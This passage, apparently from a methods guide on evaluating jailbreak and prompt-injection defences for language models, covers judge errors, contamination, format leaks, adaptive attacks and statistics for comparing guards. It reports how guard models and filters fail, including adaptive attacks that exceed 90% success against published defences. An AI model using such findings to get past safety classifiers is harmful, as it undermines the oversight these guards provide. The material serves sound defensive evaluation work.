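The ASRs that Hughes and colleagues publish are already corrected, so applying this formula to them again would be a mistake. Dividing by 1 − e instead gives the approximate ASR that the judge alone would have reported:

| Target | Share of judged successes that were false | ASR by the judge alone | Published ASR after human review |
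|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 90% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 80% | 78% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 3, 8B, with circuit breaking | 43% | 91% | 52% |

Circuit breaking lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only 9 points when scored by the automated judge alone, but by 42 points after human review. Anyone relying on the automated judge would have dismissed a defence that stopped nearly half the goals under a very persistent attack.

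Reading the 43% as a share of true failures would give a very different correction. Even with a judge that missed no successful attacks, solving the earlier formula for a would correct the 91% to (0.91 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 84%. If the 43% were instead a share of all 159 goals, the judged ASR would be about 95% and the conclusion would not change.

The corrected 52% may be too low. The attack on each goal stopped at the first answer the judge flagged, so a false positive ended the attempts early. About 60 of the circuit-breaking runs seem to have ended this way, and some might have succeeded if they had continued. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Testers can't adjust for it afterwards, because nobody knows what the remaining attempts would have produced. They would have to review each flagged answer as it arrives and continue the attack after a false positive.

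### A ranking that changes with the judge

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models with the same 250 prompts and scored each answer with two judges. The rule-based judge counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a phrase from a list of refusals. The content judge, a language model, labelled answers as harmful, partly harmful, refused or confused, and the first two labels counted as successes.

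| Model | ASR, rule-based judge | ASR, content judge | Fully harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral, 7B | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

Llama 3.1 is the least safe model according to the rule-based judge and the second safest according to the content judge. Much of the difference arises because the rule-based judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. At least 49 of Llama 3.1's 102 supposed successes were such refusals. Counting these as refusals lowers its attack success rate from 40.8% to 21.2%, close to the content judge's figure.

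Niloy and Rahaman had not yet compared the content judge with human labels, and an early check by a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did. The judge read only the first 500 characters of each answer. After seeing the results, Niloy and Rahaman also decided to count partly harmful answers as successes. If only fully harmful answers count, Phi-4 moves from third safest to second worst. The judge was a Phi-4 model, so it was also scoring its own answers. I would not use any of the three columns to choose the safest model.

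Niloy and Rahaman tested defences with the rule-based judge alone, on 20 prompts per model. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut Llama 3.1's attack success rate (ASR) from 45% to 5%. The reminder may well have helped, but it could also have changed how the model worded its refusals. If more refusals matched the judge's list, the ASR would have fallen without any change in harm. Niloy and Rahaman therefore call these results provisional.

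Such reversals also occur with judges that have no obvious faults. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a ChatGPT judge scored the same attack, Haiku's ASR was 64% and Sonnet's was 36%.

### Correcting the judge for each defence

Using several judges helps reveal a problem like this but does not settle which judge is right. Beyer and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with the HarmBench judge on more than five million answers. StrongREJECT, which defines success more strictly, gave lower attack success rates throughout, but the gap varied by up to 24 points across models. A developer who reports results from both judges at least shows readers how much the success rate depends on the choice of judge.

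Somebody has to read answers to find out which figure is closer to the truth. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack, and correcting the attack success rate if the errors differ. Beyer and colleagues suggest that developers of a new defence check about 100 of its answers by hand. Checking only the answers judged to be successful attacks can't reveal harmful answers that the judge missed.

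Suppose two defences each face 400 goals, with one attempt per goal. For each defence, people read 50 answers that the judge called harmful and 50 that it called harmless:

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR by the judge | 20% | 16% |
| Judged successes confirmed as harmful | 25 of 50 (50%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Judged failures found to be harmful | 1 of 50 (2%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Corrected ASR | 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 11.6% | 0.16 × 0.90 + 0.84 × 0.02 = 16.1% |

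B was ahead by four points before the correction, and A is ahead by about four and a half points after it. This method doesn't need a TPR or FPR from another dataset, which might not apply to these answers. If the tester already has reliable error rates for the defence, rearranging the earlier formula gives the true ASR directly:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the GPT-4 judge's rates, a measured ASR of 8.9% gives a corrected ASR of (0.089 − 0.048) / (0.868 − 0.048) = 5%. But the FPR of 4.8% comes from only 3 errors on 62 harmless answers. If a second sample of 62 contained one error, the corrected ASR would be about 8.6%, and with six errors it would be negative. When the measured ASR is close to the judge's FPR, as it will be for most strong defences, the formula is too unstable to rank them. It is then better for people to read every answer the judge flagged, which is about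 36 answers per defence for 400 goals and a measured ASR of 8.9%.

The readers also need the same written definition of success for both defences, and ideally they shouldn't know which defence produced an answer. Hughes and colleagues counted any information relevant to the harmful request as a success, even if it was incomplete. The same answers would give a lower ASR under a rule that required complete and usable instructions.

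## Why a score on a public benchmark may not carry over

Even a perfect judge can only score answers to the items in the test, but readers usually want to know how a defence will do on other items. A public benchmark can be a poor guide to that for three reasons. The defence may have seen the test items in training (contamination). The format of the items may reveal which ones are harmful. And the benchmark's attacks were collected before the new defence existed, so nobody chose them with that defence in mind.

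### Ten guards on published and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts in a study released that November. Published collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts, 800 harmful and 500 harmless. Young wrote the other 145 for the study and labelled 135 of them as prompts that a guard should block. Each guard classified every prompt once. The table gives the accuracy of five guards, meaning the share of prompts they classified correctly:

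| Guard | Published prompts | New prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the published prompts but only the fifth highest on the new ones. Young says Granite Guardian 3.2 generalises best, because its accuracy differs least between the two sets, and argues that generalisation should count for more than overall accuracy.

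However, about 38% of the published prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 was right on 66% of all harmless prompts and 50% of all harmful ones, so this difference alone would lower its accuracy by about 5 points. Judging by Young's totals, it got about half the harmful prompts right in both sets. A small gap is not a strength in itself, because a guard that classified prompts by flipping a coin would also have almost no gap.

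Some of Granite's errors may have little to do with harm. In Young's error analysis, it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts. It neither passed nor blocked more than a third of them, apparently because the scoring script could not find a verdict in its answer.

The mixture explains almost none of the fall in Qwen3Guard's score. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the published harmful prompts and 29% to 36% of the new ones.

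### Contamination or harder prompts?

Young suspects that the guards' training data included published prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder, because Young wrote them to sound like legitimate requests, while many of the published ones openly state a harmful purpose.

Some of the new labels are also open to dispute. One "boundary case" is a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a prompt in another category is a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family. Nearly all the errors in these two categories were failures to block, but a guard trained to detect harmful content has no obvious reason to block either request. The annotators agreed closely, but the guards' developers may have intended a different rule.

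Some evidence also counts against a simple contamination explanation. One of the published collections contains jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, and the guards misclassified 57% of these on average, even though the jailbreaks had been public for years.

A better control would start from a single pool of prompts. The tester splits it at random, publishes one half and keeps the other secret. The halves should be about equally hard, so a large gap between them would point to contamination. In this invented example, both guards have the 57-point gap that Young found for Qwen3Guard:

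| | Published half | Secret half | New prompts in another style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 91% | 60% | 34% |
| Guard B | 91% | 90% | 34% |

About 31 points of Guard A's score come from having seen the published half. Guard B has memorised nothing, but it can only handle prompts that resemble the pool.

### A detector that learned one kind of input

PIGuard, an open detector for prompt injection, is a real example of guard B. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) searched PIGuard's published training data for items from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data contained 1,116 BIPIA items, which included 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half and none from the test half.

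At a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, PIGuard caught 97.9% of BIPIA injections when both halves were included and 95.1% when only the test half was. Exact copies of attacks therefore added little. But when Liu ran it on two benchmarks for agents (models that use tools such as email or a calendar), its detection rate was much lower. These are the results for five of the 15 detectors in the study, each at an FPR of 1%:

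| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (1 would mean identical rankings). A 2025 comparison by the company Mozilla.ai used BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects such injections effectively, but that result may not carry over to AgentDojo.

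Liu also checked whether PIGuard did better on attacks it had seen in training. Its training data included 53 of the 62 attacks used on τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of text inside a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for the small difference to mean much, but there is no sign that having seen an attack helped PIGuard find it in an unfamiliar setting.

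Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks, and the search found no overlap between its training data and any of the test attacks. However, its training data included text that looks like tool output, so its lead may also depend on the kind of input. Its score of 37.7% on BIPIA is consistent with this.

A detector's score can also collapse because the new benchmark tests a different task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 on a test that overlapped with public data but an F1 of 0 on 200 items from JailbreakBench, and treats the drop as evidence of memorisation. However, ProtectAI's detector looks for injections, and those 200 items are plain requests, half of them harmful. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that the same detector caught 0% of plain harmful requests in another collection. An F1 of 0 is therefore to be expected even without contamination,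 although the perfect score may still be inflated.

### When the format gives away the label

A defence can do well on items it has never seen if the harmful ones look different from the harmless ones for reasons unrelated to harm. The 5,000-item test set from Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş is an extreme case. In 65.6% of its records, the text sits inside one of five fixed wrappers that imitate tool calls. Four contain only attacks, and the fifth contains only harmless text.

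A rule that checked only the wrapper would catch 72.8% of the attacks in the set with no false positives. The researchers' own rule engine, with 93 text patterns, caught 61.1% and flagged 6.0% of the harmless items.

As the section on false positives mentioned, the full defence flagged far fewer harmless texts inside a wrapper than on their own. With attacks, the wrapper had the opposite effect:

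| | Text alone | Same text in a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts flagged (747 pairs) | 21.2% | 3.2% |
| Attacks flagged (2,493 pairs) | 86.0% | 98.0% |

The defence looks better on the full set, where its detection rate was 94.8% and its false positive rate 11.7%. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, those rates were 85.8% and 21.1%.

Only part of this comes from the defence recognising a wrapper as a label. The wrappers around attacks contain suspicious phrases, so some of the extra detections may be reasonable. Of the 139 false positives that disappeared, 22 came from the faulty check that read only the first 100 characters of each input, and the harmless wrapper takes up 96 of those characters.

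The wrappers also made contamination harder to detect. The defence compares each input with a list of reference texts, and 412 of the 561 distinct texts on that list appeared word for word in the test set. Removing the overlapping items barely changed the detection rate, from 94.8% to 94.9%. But most of those items had no wrapper and were therefore among the hardest to classify. Among attacks without wrappers, the defence caught 92.4% of those on its list and 83.2% of the rest. A check for contamination has to compare items of the same kind, or a difference in difficulty can cancel out the effect.

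Combining several datasets can create the same problem by accident. Fomin trained probes on a collection in which six datasets contained only malicious examples and five only harmless ones. In those eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the label. A simple classifier identified an example's dataset correctly 96.6% of the time.

The wording of a request can also reveal its label. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, contain far more openly suspicious phrases than real attackers would probably use. Beyer and colleagues also criticise AdvBench for its repetitive structure. A guard that had learned a few dozen stock phrases could score well on such a set and still miss the same requests worded more carefully.

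Models may respond to a jailbreak's format as well as to the request inside it. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open models the same harmful requests both plainly and inside known jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%, but three models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. The researchers suggest that these models may refuse when they recognise a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Such a model would do well against known jailbreaks but might do badly against an unfamiliar one.

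Test builders can avoid the most obvious leaks by using the same neutral wrappers for harmful and harmless texts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend publishing the score of a baseline that is given only the wrapper. If that baseline does much better than chance, a high score for the real defence is hard to interpret.

### Attacks chosen before the defence existed

Clean training data and well-made items do not ensure that a benchmark tests how attackers respond to a defence. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows about the defence and adjusts to it. Real attackers can also adjust if they have enough time and can see whether their attacks succeed.

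In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of these defences had reported an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, but in the new tests the ASR was above 90% for most of the 12. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a lenient judge can't explain the difference.

A few of the defences have a static result on the same benchmark, which allows a cleaner comparison. Two methods that change the prompt, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, had an ASR as low as 1% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks and above 95% in the adaptive test. MetaSecAlign, a form of safety training, went from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit breaking had an ASR of 52% in Hughes and colleagues' tests and 100% in the adaptive test on HarmBench.

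Attacks on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did. This suggests that much of the attackers' success came from using a stronger attack, and the rest from adjusting it to MELON.

Nasr and colleagues warn that these figures do not rank the 12 defences. They generally tested each defence on its original benchmark, using the attack they thought most likely to work against it. PIGuard's figure was 71%, while those for three other detectors were above 90%, but a different attack might have closed the gap. The figures also do not show how much harder a defence makes an attack, because the researchers deliberately allowed attackers a large amount of computing power. They accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks, which may be enough for some operators.

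An adaptive test can also miss weaknesses. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while more than 500 human testers collectively succeeded every time. A low adaptive ASR is much better evidence than a low static one, but it still depends on how hard the testers tried.

### Where fixed tests remain useful

Static tests take little effort to run, and anyone can repeat them. A developer can run a guard on 1,445 stored prompts after every change, whereas testing it with hundreds of people each time would be impractical. If the next version of Lockgate misses 40 attacks that the current version catches, its developers know that something got worse, even if neither version's overall score predicts performance in real use.

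Automated adaptive attacks are harder to repeat because small details of the setup affect the result. Beyer and colleagues ran one published attack on the same Llama model in several reasonable configurations. With a system prompt, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the chat format and the numerical precision of the model. Without a system prompt, it fell to 47%. Two groups retesting the same rival defence could easily get results that differ by more than the improvement they were trying to measure.

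A poor static result is also informative, because a defence that fails against old, published attacks will fail against anyone who can copy them. There is then little need for a resource-intensive adaptive test. That test is still needed after a good static result, because withstanding published attacks doesn't show that a defence will withstand attacks adapted to it.

Fixed tests are better suited to measuring false positives, since ordinary users are not trying to trigger the filter. In Liu's study, detectors that often flagged harmless tool outputs on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.67, compared with only 0.28 for detection rates. However, false positive rates on ordinary text predicted rates on tool outputs poorly. ProtectAI's second-version detector flagged about 1% of emails but 30% of harmless AgentDojo outputs.

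### Secret, withheld and refreshed test sets

Keeping test items secret is the most direct protection against contamination. The safety benchmark from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation, has a public set for practice and a private one for official scores. Maple and colleagues also withhold the attacks used in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, partly so that developers can't train on them and partly to avoid helping attackers.

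Keeping a test set secret makes its mistakes harder to find, though. Outsiders could read older test sets, which is how they discovered that many of the prompts were harmless. Maple and colleagues plan to let auditors and trusted researchers inspect the evidence, which should help. A secret set can also leak when it is used, because a company can see any prompts sent to a model it hosts. The eight models in Maple and colleagues' study had downloadable weights, so testers could in principle run them without showing the prompts to the developers.

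Leave-one-dataset-out testing needs no secret items. The tester trains a detector on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every dataset has been left out once. When Fomin trained and tested a probe on different items from the same datasets, its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.996. When Fomin left the test dataset out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the chance that a harmless item scored higher than a harmful one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

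Some of that fall may come from combining scores from separately trained probes, which may not share a scale. But accuracy also fell on each of the six datasets with its own test split, by 1 to 25 points. The results were also hard to predict. When one dataset of injections was left out of training, a probe on a Llama model caught 98.9% of the injections in it, while a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

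This method requires retraining, so an outsider can't use it on a finished guard. Leaving out one dataset also achieves little if another in the collection came from the same templates or generator. Fomin also recommends adaptive testing because the attacks are still fixed.

The third option is to replace the items regularly. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, built a pipeline that can produce a new set of jailbreak prompts whenever the old one becomes too familiar or too easy. Every model then gets the same prompts, so the test stays repeatable until the next update. The researchers tried several ways of selecting the prompts and ran the resulting sets on ten models:

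| Test set | Average ASR | Pairs of models clearly separated |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4% | 34 of 45 |
| New set, chosen for the highest ASR | 81.8% | 32 of 45 |
| New set, balanced across harmful goals | 73.3% | 38 of 45 |

Two models count as clearly separated if the uncertainty ranges around their attack success rates (ASRs) do not overlap. The set with the highest ASR separated models no better than HarmBench did, so a harder benchmark is not necessarily more useful for comparing them.

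Scores on new items also cannot be compared directly with earlier scores. If one guard scored 90% on last year's set and a newer guard scores 80% on this year's, the newer guard may be worse or the set may be harder. Running the older guard on this year's set would show which, provided its developers have not retrained it since.

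## Sample size: when a difference between defences is real

Even when two defences are tested on the same items, one may score better only because of which items happened to be in the test. In the rewritten Lockgate abstract, Lockgate failed to stop 3 of 100 goals and the best rival failed to stop 6. Testing both on another 100 goals of the same kind could easily reverse that order.

### How precise a single rate is

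A confidence interval gives a range for the true rate, meaning the rate a tester would find with unlimited similar items. A good method for 95% intervals captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The textbook method extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate p̂, where the standard error for n items is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). For Lockgate's 3 in 100, this gives −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates. For 0 in 100, it gives exactly 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

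The Wilson interval works better for small samples and rates near 0% or 100%. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. With z = 1.96, its ends are:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Successful attacks | Measured ASR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
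| 5 of 100 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 6 of 100 | 6% | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 500 of 10,000 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |

Collecting 100 times as much data makes the interval only about ten times narrower.

The n in the formula is the number of items used to calculate the rate, which may be much smaller than the whole test. Young gives a margin of about 2.6 points either way for accuracy on all 1,445 prompts. Only 145 of those were new, so the margin on the new prompts is about 8 points. Qwen3Guard's fall of 57 points is far too large to be chance. But the small Llama Guard 3 and Granite Guardian 3.2 were two correct answers apart on the new prompts, which is well within the margin.

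### When the count is zero

If a defence has a true failure rate e, the chance of no failures in N independent trials is (1 − e)^N. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for e gives an upper limit, because any higher rate would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The limit is close to 3/N (the rule of three), but this approximation is poor for very small tests. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the exact limit after ten clean trials as 25.9%, compared with 30% by the rule.

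A guard with no false positives on the 250 safe prompts in XSTest could therefore still have an FPR of about 1.2% on prompts of that kind, which would mean blocking 12,000 of every million. The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit of 1.5% because it allows for error in both directions. Using the Wilson interval, a guard that let through none of 320 harmful prompts in *Membrane* (2026) could have a true miss rate of up to 1.2%. Guards that flagged none of 51 robot instructions in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) could have a true flag rate of up to 7%.

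Estimating a low FPR takes many more items than ruling out a high one. To get within half of the true value, a tester needs 1.96 standard errors to equal half the FPR, which requires about 15.4 × (1 − FPR)/FPR harmless items:

| True FPR | Range the tester wants | Harmless items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | About 290 |
| 1% | 0.5% to 1.5% | About 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.15% | About 15,400 |
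| 0.05% | 0.025% to 0.075% | About 30,700 |

The tester can expect about 15 false positives in every row, so the precision of the estimated rate depends mainly on the number of false positives in the test. Llama Guard 4 had one false positive in the GuardrailAgent study, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.02% to 0.56% for its false positive rate.

### How many items a comparison needs

Showing that two low rates differ takes even more data than estimating one of them. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose each defence faces its own random sample, and the tester wants an 80% chance of a significant result when the true rates are p₁ and p₂. The number of items per defence is then approximately:

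n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per model. Even a more lenient one-sided test would detect this fall only 23% of the time with AdvBench's 520 prompts and 19% with HarmBench's 400. Detecting Lockgate's apparent improvement from 6% to 3% would take about 750 goals per defence.

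Large differences need far fewer test items than small ones. Detecting a fall from 40% to 20% takes about 80 items per defence, so a small test can be enough to show that a defence improves on an undefended model. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) used only 70 attack tasks for each combination it tested. In the 11 combinations where the undefended system clearly had an ASR above about 15%, the Wilson intervals with and without the defence did not overlap.

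### Comparing results item by item

A tester can usually detect smaller differences between two defences by running both on the same goals instead of separate samples. Some goals are harder to defend against than others, and a sample with unusually many hard goals raises both ASRs. Comparing the defences goal by goal removes much of this shared variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra data.

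McNemar's test makes this comparison for results with two outcomes. Suppose Lockgate and its rival face 300 goals:

| | Rival stopped the attack | Rival let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Lockgate stopped the attack | 279 | 12 |
| Lockgate let it through | 3 | 6 |

Lockgate let 9 attacks through and the rival let 18 through. They had the same result on 285 goals, so those goals don't help decide which is better. They disagreed on the other 15, and Lockgate did better on 12. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur 3.5% of the time. The difference is significant at the 5% level. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of about 0.08.

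For larger counts, testers often use an approximation. They calculate (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, and call the difference significant when the result exceeds 3.84.

In the original test with 100 goals, the most favourable case for Lockgate is that the rival let through the same three attacks that Lockgate did, plus three more. Even then, the p-value would be 0.25.

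Totals alone may not determine the p-value. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published chart that o1 wrongly refused 18 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28. Their unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.12. A paired test would also need the results for each prompt. If Claude refused all 18 prompts that o1 refused, the models differ on only ten prompts, all in o1's favour, and the paired p-value is 0.002. If the two models refused entirely different prompts, it is about 0.18.

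### Semalith and Llama Guard 3

Semalith is a small classifier for prompt injection and other harms. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) reports the developer's own comparison of it with the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B. The paper's table of McNemar statistics covers 16 benchmarks but contains no completed tests, because Llama Guard's result for each item was not yet available. For seven benchmarks, the table gives minimum values inferred from the gap in detection rates between Llama Guard and the earlier Semalith 1.3. The other nine are marked "pending".

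The shortcut is reasonable for the seven large gaps. On the 1,501 attacks in HackaPrompt, Semalith caught 99.4% and Llama Guard 8.4%. The statistic must be above 1,300 no matter how many attacks both missed, so the difference is significant. One of the pending results can also be calculated. On the 50 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, Semalith missed four and Llama Guard none, so all four disagreements favour Llama Guard. The p-value is 0.125, so the gap of 8 points could easily be chance.

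Addagada ran McNemar's test to compare Semalith with Prompt Guard 2, an injection detector from Meta. On ToxicChat, Semalith classified 4,313 of 4,793 prompts correctly and Prompt Guard only 408, which gives a statistic of 3,727. But the test combined harmful and harmless prompts, and Prompt Guard flagged 98% of the harmless ones. The result therefore mainly reflects how readily Prompt Guard flags text, not which guard would detect more harm at the same false positive rate.

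### Items that are not independent

These methods also assume that items are independent. If a tester rewords one goal in ten ways, a guard that catches one version will probably catch most of the others. The ten versions then give less information than ten separate goals. The design effect measures this loss:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here, m is the number of items in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always identical. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the 1,000 consist of ten rewordings of each of 100 goals:

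| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% interval for the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 3.4% to 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 2.7% to 9.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% |

Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in an interval formula gives only an approximate interval. A common alternative is to resample whole groups. A program draws 100 goals at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten rewordings of each. It recalculates the ASR, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) does this in a multilingual test by resampling families of prompts that share a source.

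Testing on related prompts can reduce precision slightly or greatly. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that their 5,000 items formed at most 1,286 independent groups, but resampling by group widened the interval for their defence's FPR only from 10.2–13.4% to 9.6–13.9%. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, tested 33 guards and general-purpose models, and the loss of precision there was much larger. One of its jailbreak sets contains more than 8,000 harmful prompts, all built from the same ten requests. The design effect is about 53, so the set gives only as much precision as roughly 155 independent prompts. After allowing for such groups, two of ten differences in jailbreak detection were no longer significant.

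### Many comparisons

With a p-value cut-off of 0.05, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good defences will wrongly show a difference. If a developer compares two such defences on 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the cut-off by the number of comparisons.

Waibl and colleagues applied it to ten comparisons among the five systems with the highest detection rates. Qwen3Guard 8B was first on 1,100 harmful prompts, about two points ahead of both of these rivals:

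| Rival | Only Qwen3Guard caught | Only the rival caught | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 34 | 12 | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3B | 46 | 25 | 0.018 |

With ten comparisons, the cut-off is 0.005, so only the lead over PolyGuard is significant. The lead over Ministral is almost the same size but less certain, because the two systems disagreed on more prompts. Comparing all 276 pairs of systems would have lowered the cut-off to about 0.0002, and neither lead would have been significant.

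Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. On these ten p-values, all three methods lead to the same conclusions. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that applies such corrections to every pair of models, including pairs the developer might prefer not to report.

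Semalith's lead over Prompt Guard on the WildJailbreak benchmark has a p-value of 0.019. Addagada ran at least 16 tests of this kind, so the Bonferroni cut-off would be about 0.003 and the lead would not be statistically significant.

### Repeated runs

The same model can also respond differently to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A single answer matched the majority verdict on 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three answers matched it on about 95%. The overall ASR should vary less than the verdicts on individual prompts, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

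Miller separates the variation between items from the variation between answers to the same item. With n items and K answers to each:

Variance of the average = (variance between items + variance between answers / K) / n

Repeating a test on the same questions reduces only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds. Ten runs on each of 100 goals therefore give a less precise estimate than one run on each of 1,000 different goals.

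Guard models seem to vary less from run to run. Waibl and colleagues ran their content moderation tests five times, and for every system the variation between runs was smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Each of their McNemar comparisons led to the same conclusion in all five runs. But GPT-5.2's detection rate on harmful prompts fell by 4.3 points over about six months, for reasons they could not identify. Two defences that depend on a company's hosted model should therefore be tested at about the same time.

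### Errors that more data does not reduce

All of this concerns sampling error. Testing more independent items reduces that error but doesn't reduce bias. If a judge's false positives give a perfect defence a measured ASR of 5%, testing it on 10,000 goals will give an interval of about 4.6% to 5.4%, which is narrow but excludes the true ASR of 0%.

Semalith 1.4 flagged none of 208 harmless prompts, with a Wilson upper limit of 1.8%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 of the same prompts (6.3%). All 13 disagreements favour Semalith, so McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0002. But 169 rows of Semalith's training data overlapped with these prompts, which may explain part of the difference. Neither the upper limit nor the p-value accounts for that overlap.

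## Comparing a new defence with one published baseline

With 20 defences in use, there are 190 pairs to compare, and few developers have time to rerun the other 19. Most pick one well-known baseline, such as a version of Llama Guard, and report how much their defence improves on it.

### The case for a common anchor

With one baseline, each developer has to run only one defence besides their own. Readers could also compare defences from papers that have nothing else in common. Suppose one paper shows that Lockgate lets through a fifth as many attacks as Llama Guard 3, and another shows that a rival lets through half as many as Llama Guard 3. Readers then have some reason to prefer Lockgate, even though nobody has run it side by side with the rival.

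Medical researchers often face the same problem, because companies tend to test a new drug against a placebo and not against a competitor's drug. One standard answer is the adjusted indirect comparison, or Bucher's method, which Heiner Bucher and colleagues described in 1997. If one study compares A with C and another compares B with C, then:

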